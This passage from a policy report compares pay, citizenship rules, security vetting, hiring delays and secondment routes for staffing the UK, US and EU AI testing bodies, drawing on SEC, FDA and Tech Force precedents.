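Each level's fixed band limits the allowance, so a recruit who wants more has to qualify for a higher level. The scale probably stops at £145,000 because of the Treasury's rules on senior pay. When AISI set its scale, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a minister, had to approve public appointments at £150,000 or more. That threshold was originally set in 2010 at the prime minister's salary, which was £142,500 at the time. By staying £5,000 below the threshold, AISI could hire its most senior engineers without asking a minister to approve each one.

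The allowance covers far more of the workforce than any American exception, partly because the AI Security Institute interprets "technical" broadly. Its *Technical Programme Manager, AISI* offered the allowance for a job planning and coordinating other people's projects. These posts are also outside the pay framework that the British government created for its other digital specialists, because that framework's salaries were too low for frontier AI expertise or its job descriptions did not fit it.

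AISI evidently still sees pay as a problem. In its mid-2026 advert for a pay specialist, the institute describes senior pay, the technical allowance and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer, and asks for help with "non-standard reward approaches".

British law normally requires departments to fill posts through open competition, so AISI needs a separate permission to hire without it. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the regulator let AISI recruit a small number of people this way, within set conditions, and later raised the number. That permission does not cover salaries, so AISI also needs pay approval to make a quick offer at £145,000.

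### Fixed grades in the EU

The EU's Staff Regulations fix a monthly salary for every grade and step. The European Commission cannot add an allowance for AI skills unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments together change this law. The Commission can still adjust pay through the type of contract and the grade it attaches to a post.

Permanent officials and temporary agents share one set of grades. The lead scientific adviser's high grade allows a basic salary of up to €15,000 a month. Contract agents have a separate, lower scale with four function groups, from manual work (I) to professional work (IV). Within a group, the Commission sets a recruit's grade by qualifications and years of experience. A recruit who has spent three years testing unreleased models at a laboratory therefore enters on the same grade as one with three years in any other relevant job.

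The AI Office is expanding mainly through contract agents. The European Commission estimates in *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) that it will have about 40 such posts over 2027, all for enforcing the AI Act. They would add more than a quarter to the staff of 140 that it reported earlier in 2026. The Commission is recruiting technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but has not published how many of each it wants. Contracts start at one year and can run to six years in total.

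Even the number of posts is provisional, because it depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. None of the 40 posts pays above the scale. The closest thing to an exception is the special adviser, whose fee the Commission negotiates individually. Special advisers usually have another employer and serve for a limited period, so the role suits a professor who advises a few days a month better than an engineer who runs tests every day.

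### Agencies that Congress took off the ordinary scale

The US government has faced this problem before, with bank examiners and then with securities lawyers and drug reviewers. In 1989, after hundreds of savings banks collapsed, Congress let the federal bank regulators set their own pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices stock markets, stayed on the General Schedule until January 2002, when Congress let it set pay for all its staff and told it to seek pay comparable to the bank regulators'. Those regulators had been paying 24% to 39% more than the SEC for similar work.

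About a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, before the change, according to a 2001 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2000 the turnover rate among the SEC's lawyers, accountants and examiners was about 15%, more than twice the rate for comparable jobs across the government. Most of the federal workers in that comparison were on the same pay scale, so the scale alone cannot explain the difference. The best explanation is that Wall Street firms wanted the SEC's staff more than private employers wanted other government lawyers.

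Departures slowed after 2002. The earlier loss of one-third over three years is about 11% a year, whereas turnover across the SEC has since been roughly 4% to 8% in most years. Not all of the improvement can be credited to pay. A slump in technology shares cut the Nasdaq index by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002, which left law firms and banks with fewer jobs to offer. The Enron and WorldCom scandals also gave the SEC a larger budget and more prominent work. A convincing test of the effect of pay would compare SEC lawyers with lawyers in similar demand at agencies that stayed on the old scale during the same years.

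Higher pay was slower to fill vacancies. After the scandals, Congress funded more than 800 new posts at the SEC, and the commission struggled to fill them even with its new salaries. In July 2003 Congress passed another law that let the SEC hire accountants, economists and examiners without the standard competitive process. Higher pay probably helped the SEC keep its staff, but slow hiring rules still held up recruitment.

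The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a more recent case with a higher pay ceiling. In 2016 its drug-review centre had more than 700 vacancies, and the centre's director, Janet Woodcock, complained that drug companies could pay reviewers about twice as much. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law that December, let the FDA pay scientific, technical and professional staff who work on medical products up to the president's salary of $400,000. The act did not limit the number of these posts.

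The evidence on the pay law's effects is weaker for the FDA than for the SEC. The FDA's agreements with industry kept adding posts, so later vacancy counts reflect growth as well as difficulty in hiring. In January 2022 the GAO still reported that private-sector salaries made it hard for the FDA to recruit, and it recommended an agency-wide workforce plan. The dismissal of about 3,500 FDA employees in 2025 makes later figures useless for judging the law.

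Both precedents also involve much smaller gaps than the one in AI. A raise of 39%, the most that the bank regulators' advantage would justify, would give the junior engineer in the earlier example another $47,000 a year against a gap of $245,000, and the senior researcher $76,000 against $741,000. An FDA-style ceiling of $400,000 would cover the junior engineer's whole laboratory package of $390,000 but leave the senior researcher about $495,000 a year short. Congress could therefore expect a higher ceiling to help most with people early in their careers. The SEC and FDA histories offer no evidence about whether agencies can keep people who could earn five times as much elsewhere.

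### The case against higher pay, and the replies

AISI's pay specialist post pays £44,620, and the advert places it at the grade of senior executive officer. That salary is exactly 5% above the old Level 4 base of £42,495, which suggests that a Level 4 researcher holds the same civil service grade. The researcher earns £85,000 to £95,000, about twice as much, and the difference is entirely the allowance. Testing a model also depends on people who negotiate access, manage security and write for ministers, and they may resent being paid half as much as the researchers.

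Supporters of the allowance can answer that fairness has more than one meaning. The researcher and the pay specialist are equals within the grade, but the researcher has offers from outside government that the specialist does not. An agency that ignores this difference will fill its policy jobs and leave its engineering jobs vacant. The SEC avoided the conflict by raising everyone's pay, which cost much more. A smaller agency that pays only its engineers more saves money but has to keep deciding who counts as an engineer, as AISI's allowance for programme managers shows.

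Agencies could also move scarce specialists out of the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research centre, which a university or non-profit would run under a long-term contract. Its staff would not be federal employees, so the General Schedule would not apply. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory works this way. The centre would still need enough funding to pay higher salaries. The federation's example of a full-sized centre, the Software Engineering Institute, has about 700 staff and a yearly budget of $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per person for salaries, computers, buildings and other expenses. A new centre also takes about 18 months to set up, by which time laboratories may have released several generations of models.

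Cost is a stronger objection to higher pay in Washington than in London. Giving 100 technical staff at AISI an extra £50,000 each would cost £5 million a year before payroll taxes, about 8% of AISI's £66 million budget. AISI could probably find the money, so the main obstacle there is permission. Raising 35 people at CAISI from the ordinary cap to the vice president's salary would cost about $3.3 million, a third of the $10 million that Congress gave it for 2026. The same raise would take about 3% of a $100 million budget. The bills that raise the number of experts will therefore do little unless Congress also raises the budget.

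Critics of a general raise also point out that much of the money would go to people who would have come anyway. In the earlier example, only three of the ten recruits had laboratory offers. A $50,000 raise for all ten would cost $500,000 a year, or about $167,000 for each of the three people whose decision it might change. Paying the raise only to those three would cost $150,000, which is the argument for small, targeted authorities like NIST's. But managers would need to know who has a serious outside offer, and if they pay more to anyone who produces one, they give all their staff a reason to apply to laboratories.

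The last objection is about funding. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the testing unit could charge fees to AI developers that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It would also charge the private auditors it licenses. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the unit's director could spend them without waiting for Congress. If six companies shared a $100 million budget, each would pay about $17 million a year, or 1% of what Anthropic spent on staff in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

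The FDA has relied on industry fees since 1992, and they now supply nearly half its budget. Critics argue that an agency whose payroll depends on drug companies will hesitate to reject their drugs. This concern is greater for an AI testing unit, because the FDA collects from hundreds of companies and the unit would collect from a handful. If one stopped paying, the unit could lose several evaluators. The draft provides some protection by having the director set the fees by public rule, at no more than the unit's costs, so a company could not bargain over its own bill or withhold payment after an unwelcome result. Companies would also have no rival American agency to move to, whereas a bank can change its regulator by changing its charter.

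Those protections cover the funding but not access to models. The draft's fees would make the unit's salaries more secure, but because testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes CAISSI's findings could keep paying the fee and decline to provide its next model.

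## Hiring barriers other than pay, and why some specialists accept less

Higher salaries would help an agency recruit only people whom it may legally employ and who are still available when the offer arrives. More pay could make up for some obstacles. An engineer who would rather not live in Brussels, for example, might accept a job there for an extra €40,000 a year. But more pay could not make up for lacking the citizenship a job requires.

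Each barrier also shrinks the pool left by the others. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 engineers could do an evaluator's job and would accept the salary. If 60 have the right citizenship, three-quarters of those are able and willing to go through security vetting, and two-thirds of that group are still available after a six-month wait, the agency can choose from 30. If it hired fast enough to lose nobody to the wait, it could choose from 45. To reach 45 through pay alone, it would have to start with 150 qualified engineers willing to accept the salary.

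| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Almost any nationality for technical jobs | US citizens, with few exceptions | EU citizens, with rare exceptions |
| Security vetting | Some jobs; needs 2 to 10 or more years of UK residence | Several months to over a year where a job needs it | Not among the conditions in the 2026 call |
| Time to hire | Not published | 3 to 6 months even by fast routes | Several months |
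| Trial period | Usually 6 months | One year or more | 9 months |
| Location | London or six other British cities | Washington or San Francisco | Brussels |

### Citizenship and nationality

The AI Office's 2026 call for contract staff is open only to EU citizens who know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough for the job, according to the European Commission. The citizenship rule has excluded British engineers since Britain left the EU. Many of them work in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. AISI, by contrast, can hire a French engineer from DeepMind's London office. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer in 2025 that the pool of AI specialists with a European nationality is "very small". Pal added that many of them move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels.

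The Commission can make exceptions, but doing so can provoke political opposition. In 2023 it chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist, a post that influences fines on large technology companies. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission preferred a European for the AI Office's top scientific post. An official who wanted to hire an American engineer to investigate American laboratories would probably face the same objection.

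Within the EU, the Commission also tries to keep a balance among 27 nationalities. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer in 2025 that this was probably an unwritten political wish. It has since become a written rule. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 6.11.2025 on the general provisions for implementing Article 27* (2025) sets a guiding rate for each country, which is the minimum share of staff that its citizens should make up:

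**guiding rate = 0.8 × share of seats in the European Parliament + 0.2 × share of EU population**

Germany has 96 of the 720 seats in the European Parliament (13.3%) and about 18.6% of the EU's population, so its guiding rate is about 14.4%. The Commission counts a nationality as under-represented when its share of staff in the usual recruitment grades stays below 80% of its guiding rate for two or three years in a row. For Germans, that threshold is about 11.5%. When a nationality is under-represented, managers may have to interview at least one suitable candidate from that country for each post, prefer that candidate if two are equally good, or work towards a target, but they cannot reserve posts for that nationality.

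These measures apply to permanent officials and temporary agents. The Commission only monitors the nationalities of contract agents, unless it decides that an imbalance among them is affecting its other staff, so the measures do not currently apply to the roughly 40 posts that the AI Office plans for 2027. A July 2026 advert from the office's parent department encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but states that merit will decide (European Commission, 2026). National balance therefore probably slows the AI Office's hiring somewhat but loses it few good candidates, and it matters much less than the citizenship rule.

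A 1976 executive order reserves most ordinary federal jobs in the United States for citizens and nationals. Security clearances are also limited to citizens, and the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says this excludes a significant portion of the AI experts working in the country.

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, which are the hardest to fill, and sponsors their visas. Its policy and operations staff still have to meet ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or permanent residence.

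### Security vetting and drug rules

The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information" (material from intelligence sources and methods) can take from six months to over a year. Some American evaluators don't need a clearance, because CAISI leads the unclassified tests. But the White House's June 2026 order made the threshold of cyber ability classified, so someone without a clearance could help build a hacking test without being allowed to know which score would trigger government action.

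Candidates can keep their old jobs while they wait for a security clearance, so the delay mostly hurts the agency. It has to plan its cyber team a year ahead, although each new generation of models changes the skills it needs. The Institute for Law & AI recommends more investigators, wider use of interim clearances, and agreement among agencies to accept each other's checks. Interim clearances would help most with engineers who do mainly unclassified work in their first months.

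Drug rules exclude some people and deter others. Federal law bars agencies from granting a clearance to anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, including cannabis, which adults in California can buy under state law. Agencies judge past use case by case, and applicants must answer questions about it truthfully under penalty of law. The institute suggests that the problem is worst for recruiting in Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common, and proposes shorter look-back periods and more waivers. It doesn't estimate how many candidates the rules turn away, and the agencies are unlikely to know either, since people who expect to fail seldom apply.

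British security vetting makes it harder for AISI to hire foreigners. The two more common levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten or more. An American who moves to London to join AISI can start at once in a job that doesn't require vetting, but may have to wait a decade to do the most secret work. AISI avoids much of the problem by requiring vetting only for certain roles.

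### Waiting for an offer, and the trial period

Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI. One reason is that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to tell a good specialist, such as an elicitation engineer, from one who only talks well. These managers need to borrow experts to read applications, but the agency's few experts are busy testing models.

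Applicants to the AI Office go through more steps. They register in a central EU database, fill in a separate form for the office, and wait for a vacancy. If their profile is among the best matches, they may have to sit a computer-based multiple-choice test, attend an interview, or both, and the Commission still doesn't have to make an offer. The 2026 call closed on 8 September and covered posts to be filled throughout 2027, so a successful applicant could wait anywhere from under four months to over fifteen to start. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

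Technical applicants to AISI send a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. A technology company's hiring process would be similar.

A new recruit then has to get through a trial period. EU contract agents above the lowest group serve nine months, which is most of the one-year contract that the AI Office first offers. In early 2025, the US administration dismissed thousands of federal employees who were still in their trial periods, including dozens at NIST. Under an executive order that April, *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service*, a new employee's job ends with the trial unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest. A laboratory engineer who moves to the government may therefore give up unvested shares for a job that could end within a year.

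Together, these delays have slowed the AI Office's hiring. When the Commission announced the office in May 2024, Euronews (2024) reported that it would employ 140 people, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. It had about 100 staff a year later and more than 125 in autumn 2025, when it hoped to add another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of 160. Pisonero Hernández still put the number at only "more than 140" in 2026, a net gain of about 40 people a year since the announcement.

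AISI had about 90 technical staff by August 2025, less than two years after its launch, and told Transformer that it employed around 250 people. That is far above the minimum of about 110 implied by its technical headcount, so AISI probably has many more policy and operations staff than similar bodies. The AI Office's safety unit reached just over 40 people at about the same age. It still had about 40 in September 2026, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The report also found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement. The office is trying to expand, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported an addition of 38 people to monitor AI companies. They are probably the contract staff that the office was advertising for at the time.

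AISI's open nationality rule was only one of several advantages that could explain why it grew faster than the AI Office. It could pay technical staff more than the civil service scale, and it began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It also had unusual freedom from normal procedures, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to "great startups within government". According to Uuk, AISI's staff could also concentrate on advanced models because they had no law to enforce. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Citizenship rules and slow hiring cannot explain these moves, because both bodies had already cleared them to work, but pay, the work itself or a preference for London could.

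### Vacancies at the top

The AI Office opened without a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. In June 2024 an internal source expected both posts to be filled that summer (Agence Europe, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office*, 2024). The safety post stayed empty for 18 months, until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025).

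The adviser's post took even longer. The Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. It opened the search to outsiders only when it found nobody suitable, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. The public advert ran in November and December 2024 and drew "dozens of applications", a senior official told Euronews. In December 2025 the Commission still had no adviser, although its rules for general-purpose models had applied since August.

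The post eventually went to Alessandro Abate, a University of Oxford professor who works on ways to verify that automated systems behave correctly, according to the university's announcement, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The announcement is undated but describes the EU as beginning to enforce key parts of the AI Act, which places it around August 2026. The search therefore took about two years, including about 20 months after applications closed.

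Low pay alone does not explain this delay. The salary was well below what a leading laboratory would offer, but the post attracted dozens of applicants. The Commission lost the first months to an internal search, although Petropoulos and Reddel had argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that it was very unlikely to find a leading AI scientist that way. It then took more than a year to choose among the applicants. Higher pay might have attracted stronger candidates, and perhaps led to a quicker decision, but the Commission has not said how good the applicants were.

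Petropoulos and Reddel also predicted that the office would struggle to recruit scientists without a well-qualified adviser, which was only partly right. The safety unit filled slowly during the vacancy, but its early members included Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. The vacancy may have harmed the office's work more than its recruitment, because the office had to prepare its methods for testing models without the scientist who was supposed to lead that work.

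The American unit has changed leaders quickly. Chris Fall became director in April 2026, after the White House removed Collin Burns within days, and resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. A department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. In early November, the unit still had no permanent director, according to ABC News.

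If the official's account is right, the unit has not had a director who was meant to stay since Burns left. If it is wrong, a director quit after three months. Either would discourage an applicant. A new evaluator at CAISSI cannot know who will set the unit's priorities next year, defend it in budget disputes, and deal with companies over access to models. No published evidence shows how many candidates this has put off. The unit has lost staff and lists no vacancies, which would fit a shortage of either applicants or money.

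### Why people take the pay cut

An engineer with an offer from an AI laboratory needs a reason to accept lower pay in a public job. In the earlier American example, the difference was $245,000 a year for someone with a new PhD. Agencies mainly offer influence over policy, along with the chance to see models from several companies and work with colleagues who share a concern about AI risk.

Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI in April 2024. He gave two main reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also expected to have much more impact at AISI than on a laboratory's safety team, because so few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all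 but one thought AISI was the better choice.

Irving was also uneasy about laboratory work. Safety research inside a company makes models safer, but it can also help the company build stronger ones sooner. He believed that the benefits often outweighed this harm, but still found the argument hard to live with day to day. Moving to an agency relieves this discomfort for people who share it, so they will accept lower pay.

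By his account, he had real influence. Within days of starting, he was helping to word the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. At first, about 80% of his advisory work was on structured arguments for why a system is safe. By the end, about 80% was on other subjects, and he was advising most of AISI's research teams. A researcher who wants to spend the whole day on experiments might see that change as a loss.

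In 2026 Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave for family reasons, return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start an alignment research non-profit. He called AISI his favourite job so far, said his reasons for joining still held, and planned to keep advising it. The obstacle was location. AISI offers offices in seven British cities and occasional remote work abroad, which does not suit someone whose family needs to live in California.

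When he left DeepMind, he thought he was largely giving up technical safety work, because the laboratories had larger computers and deeper access to their models. He later called this "a bad take". He wrote that some work does need a company's full access, but that laboratories' safety teams tend to pursue a narrow set of strategies and leave many others for outsiders. Other laboratory researchers may well share his original view and so overestimate what they would lose by joining an agency. An agency can correct that belief much more cheaply than it can raise salaries, for example by publishing good research.

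AISI offers staff early access to models from several companies, opportunities to publish, and work that isn't tied to a product. Evaluators at its American counterpart, CAISI, can also see unreleased models, but they can no longer publish their assessments. Researchers use published work to show future employers what they can do, so the ban removes part of what would make up for lower pay.

The AI Office can offer recruits legal power. *The AI Office is hiring*, a pitch to applicants on artificialintelligenceact.eu, stressed that the office can require companies to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and does not depend on their goodwill for access. This should appeal to people who doubt that voluntary testing changes much. It will appeal less if enforcement is slow, as Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in autumn 2026.

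Savings make it easier to act on all of these motives. An engineer with $5 million in vested shares could live comfortably on a public salary by also withdrawing 4%, or $200,000, each year, an option that a graduate with debts lacks. Agencies may therefore find it easier to recruit laboratory staff once their shares have vested, even though the yearly pay gap is widest for them.

Irving's essays are good evidence that these motives exist, but they don't reliably show how common the motives are. He wrote both essays partly to recruit others, and people who turned AISI down seldom publish their reasons.

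### Whether higher pay drives out motivated applicants

If people join for the mission, a higher salary might attract applicants who care only about the money. Economists have tested this in real recruitment campaigns, none of which involved AI.

In 2011 the Mexican government was recruiting about 350 development agents to work in some of the country's poorest municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, randomly assigned each recruitment site to advertise a salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary drew applicants who scored better on reasoning tests, had earned more in previous jobs, and scored no lower on motivation for public service. People offered the higher salary were also more likely to accept the job. A 1% higher wage produced about 2% more recruits.

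Candidates in Mexico were much less likely to accept a job that was far from home or in a municipality with worse conditions, but a higher salary partly offset this. This suggests that a Brussels allowance would attract some engineers who now stay in Paris or Amsterdam.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in recruiting for a new community health job in Zambia. Pay was the same in all 48 districts, but the recruitment posters differed. In some districts, chosen at random, they stressed service to the community, and in the others they stressed the chance of promotion to better-paid medical posts. The career posters attracted applicants who were less concerned with helping others on average, but this difference was confined to the less able applicants, whom the selection panels mostly rejected. The people hired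 through the career posters made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by 25% relative to the other districts.

A third experiment found the opposite. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) varied the earnings advertised for a new job as a village health promoter in Uganda. Applicants took higher earnings as a sign that the job did less for the community. This discouraged the people who most wanted to help from applying, and those people stayed longer and performed better when hired. The job was unfamiliar, so the pay was one of the few clues to what it involved. AI specialists know much more about AISI before they apply, and its top salary is so far below a laboratory's that few would think people work there for the money.

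If the Mexican estimate applied to AISI, raising a £90,000 salary to £120,000 would attract about two-thirds more recruits. That is probably too optimistic for the engineers AISI most needs. The Mexican salaries were close to what applicants could earn elsewhere, whereas a £30,000 raise is about $40,000, or about a sixth of the $245,000 gap in the American example. The extra recruits would come mostly from universities and ordinary software companies. Some would be able enough to train, but training takes time and supervision from people who already know the work.

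The experiments also measured different qualities from those that matter most in an evaluator. A reasoning test does not show who can get the most out of a new model in a week, and concern for village health is a weak guide to whether someone would report an awkward result about a former employer. The Zambian result depended on panels that could recognise applicants who were both able and motivated, but public agencies often lack people who can judge AI skills. AISI could test its own adverts in the same way, varying how much they stress salary, influence or future careers. With a few dozen technical hires a year, though, it would need several years to detect an effect as large as the one in Zambia.

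## Secondments, fellowships and short-term appointments

An engineer who would not leave a laboratory permanently might still join a testing body for a year or two, especially if they could return to their old job. A short posting also limits the total earnings they give up. For the junior engineer in the American example, the loss would be $490,000 over two years, half the four-year figure. Governments have several legal routes for such postings, but in the United States the route with the most generous terms excludes people who work for companies, and so nearly everyone at the frontier laboratories.

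### Routes into an American agency

| Route | Employer during the posting | Who pays | Longest stay | Main limit | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Usually the home institution | Agency, home institution or both | 2 years, plus 2 more | No company employees | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year |
| Expert or consultant | Agency | Agency, up to about $163,000 a year (2025), unless the person waives pay | 2 years if mostly full-time, no limit for occasional work | No work that regular staff do | Up to several months |
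| Schedule A | Agency | Agency, on the General Schedule | 60 days a year to 4 years in all, depending on the clause | Depends on the clause | Weeks to 6 months |
| NIST guest researcher | Home institution | Usually the home institution | Set by agreement | Not a federal employee | Varies |

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a university, non-profit or federally funded research centre can lend an employee to a federal agency. The two sides negotiate the cost, and the agency may pay all, part or none of the salary. A professor can therefore spend two years at CAISSI on a university salary. People on these postings can lead projects but cannot supervise federal staff. After four years without a real break, they must return to their home institution for at least 12 months, and the posting ends at once if they leave that institution.

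Companies cannot lend staff this way. In a November 2025 report, the Institute for Law & AI notes that the ban extends to public benefit corporations, companies with a social purpose written into their charters. Anthropic is one. The institute thought OpenAI, which combines a non-profit with a company, might qualify, depending on which part employed the person. Independent researchers cannot use the route either, because they have no institution to lend them.

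A laboratory engineer could still get in indirectly. The rules require only 90 days' employment at the lending institution, so the engineer could resign, join a non-profit evaluator such as METR, and move to CAISI three months later. But the engineer would then lose the laboratory job and any unvested shares, which a temporary posting is meant to let them keep.

Agencies can hire experts and consultants from anywhere, including the laboratories, but these experts may not do the work of regular employees or fill in when the agency is short-staffed. That rules out the help an overstretched testing team needs most. CAISI has its own staff to run hacking tests, so it could not bring in a laboratory engineer to help with them. It could probably ask a virologist whether a harmless substitute task resembles the dangerous one. Experts who waive their federal pay may keep collecting a salary from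 their outside employer, so a willing laboratory could lend someone at no cost to the government. Agencies have used this power sparingly. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, had nine unpaid experts in 2021, after two in the previous two years.

Schedule A is a list of exceptions to normal federal hiring. One covers any "critical hiring need", but only for 30 days, with one 30-day extension. Another lets agencies hire university faculty for up to 130 working days a year, and a third covers fellowships and exchanges with industry for up to four years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the list, can add exceptions without an act of Congress. It could create one for AI evaluators, but it could not raise their pay.

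Some short-term staff can also keep their outside income. An agency may designate someone a special government employee if it expects the person to serve no more than 130 days in the next 365, about half a working year. The designation is only a legal status, so the agency still has to appoint the person by one of the other routes. Special government employees face looser conflict-of-interest rules than ordinary officials and may draw their normal outside salary even on days they work for the government. A laboratory engineer could therefore serve 60 days under the critical-need clause without losing pay, but could not work on anything that directly affects the laboratory's finances, which probably includes tests of its own models.

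In December 2025 CAISI told experts that they could also work with it as guest researchers or through non-profit collaborations. NIST's guest researchers join its projects under an agreement and normally stay on someone else's payroll. This arrangement suits work on methods, such as checking whether a benchmark is statistically sound. A company that has shared an unreleased model in confidence may be less willing to let a guest from another organisation work on it.

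These routes skip the ranking of applicants that slows ordinary federal hiring, but they still take months. For an IPA posting, lawyers on both sides must agree on the terms. The agency must also certify a new lender as eligible, and it cannot start until it has a particular candidate in mind. Certification is permanent and other agencies can rely on it, so METR's second posting should go faster than its first. Consultants wait while officials check that the job does not overlap with regular staff's work. Building passes, computers and access to files then normally take a few more weeks. IFP treats IPA postings and staff on loan from other agencies as stopgaps that would not be enough even for the smaller of its two plans for CAISI.

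### US Tech Force

The largest American experiment with temporary technical staff is US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025. According to FedScoop's *OPM launches Tech Force to recruit technologists to government*, it aimed to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two years each, and OPM's director, Scott Kupor, hoped the first cohort would start work by the end of March.

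OPM advertises the posts and tests the applicants. Agencies choose from the resulting list, employ the fellows, set their work and pay all the costs. *GPPA Chapter 11 Changes*, a federal payroll notice from the National Finance Center, gives the legal basis as the Schedule A clause on fellowships and exchanges. Fortune (2025) reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, mostly at grades 13 and 14. This is well above the $121,000 at the bottom of CAISI's December 2025 range, but Kupor conceded that people who want to maximise their earnings would do better in the private sector.

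Companies offer training and mentors, and may nominate their own staff, mainly engineering managers to lead the teams. OPM named 29 partners at the launch, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google Public Sector, Google's arm for government customers. Anthropic was not on the list. Nominees become full-time federal employees, so they must take unpaid leave or resign. OPM expects that they can keep their deferred shares, subject to checks by company and ethics officials. FedScoop reported that the programme was still waiting in late May 2026 for its first management-level hire from industry to start.

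The engineers also started late. Agencies had hired roughly 200 people by May 2026, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and "just about 500" by 17 November, half the goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). At the June to November pace, the programme would reach its goal around May 2027, about 17 months after its launch. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed slow onboarding. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote in a post that the preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and was then temporarily put on leave.

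The Presidential Management Fellows scheme, which ended in 2025, had already shown the weakness of this design. OPM chose the finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. On average over the scheme's last ten years, half the finalists never got a federal job, according to *US Tech Force*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and many finalists probably gave up during the wait. Tech Force splits selection and hiring in the same way. Kupor wants to fill 60% of federal vacancies from shared lists of candidates, but Federal News Network (2026) pointed out that once a list exists, the speed of hiring depends on each agency.

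There is no public sign that any of the 500 went to AI testing. The programme's list of typical projects includes AI implementation, application development and data modernisation, but not evaluation. LawAI argued that adding evaluation would help recruitment because it is interesting national security work that is rarely available outside government. The rules did not prevent this. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, took part in the programme, and by March 2026 it had its own instructions for hiring fellows, *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026).

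Money is the more likely obstacle. Ten fellows would have enlarged the testing unit by a quarter or more. At the middle of the pay range, their salaries would have cost $1.75 million a year, or about $3.15 million with overheads, using IFP's multiplier of 1.8. That is nearly a third of the $10 million the unit gets from Congress. Tech Force supplies candidates but the agency must pay them, so the programme helps agencies that have spare budget and too few applicants. If CAISI has enough applicants but too little money, the programme does little for it.

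It's unclear whether the government will keep the people it recruits. Kupor said in a television interview that he expected many fellows to move to private companies after two years, and also that he wanted talent "resident in government long term" (OPM, *ICYMI*). A House bill would make it easier for fellows to stay (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). LawAI had suggested a simpler step, an executive order letting former fellows apply for permanent posts without competing against the public, as Peace Corps volunteers can.

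Other federal schemes resemble Tech Force but are smaller or have a different purpose. The U.S. Digital Corps places early-career technologists for two years. In July 2026 it graduated its largest class so far (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), probably the 2024 intake of 70. The Pentagon's "War Force" also recruits young people for two years, to help the military use AI (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*).

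### Fellowships with outside funding

Private funders can pay for government staff where agencies can't. An agency usually cannot take a foundation's money directly, so the foundation gives the money to the lending institution, which keeps paying the fellow during a posting under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA).

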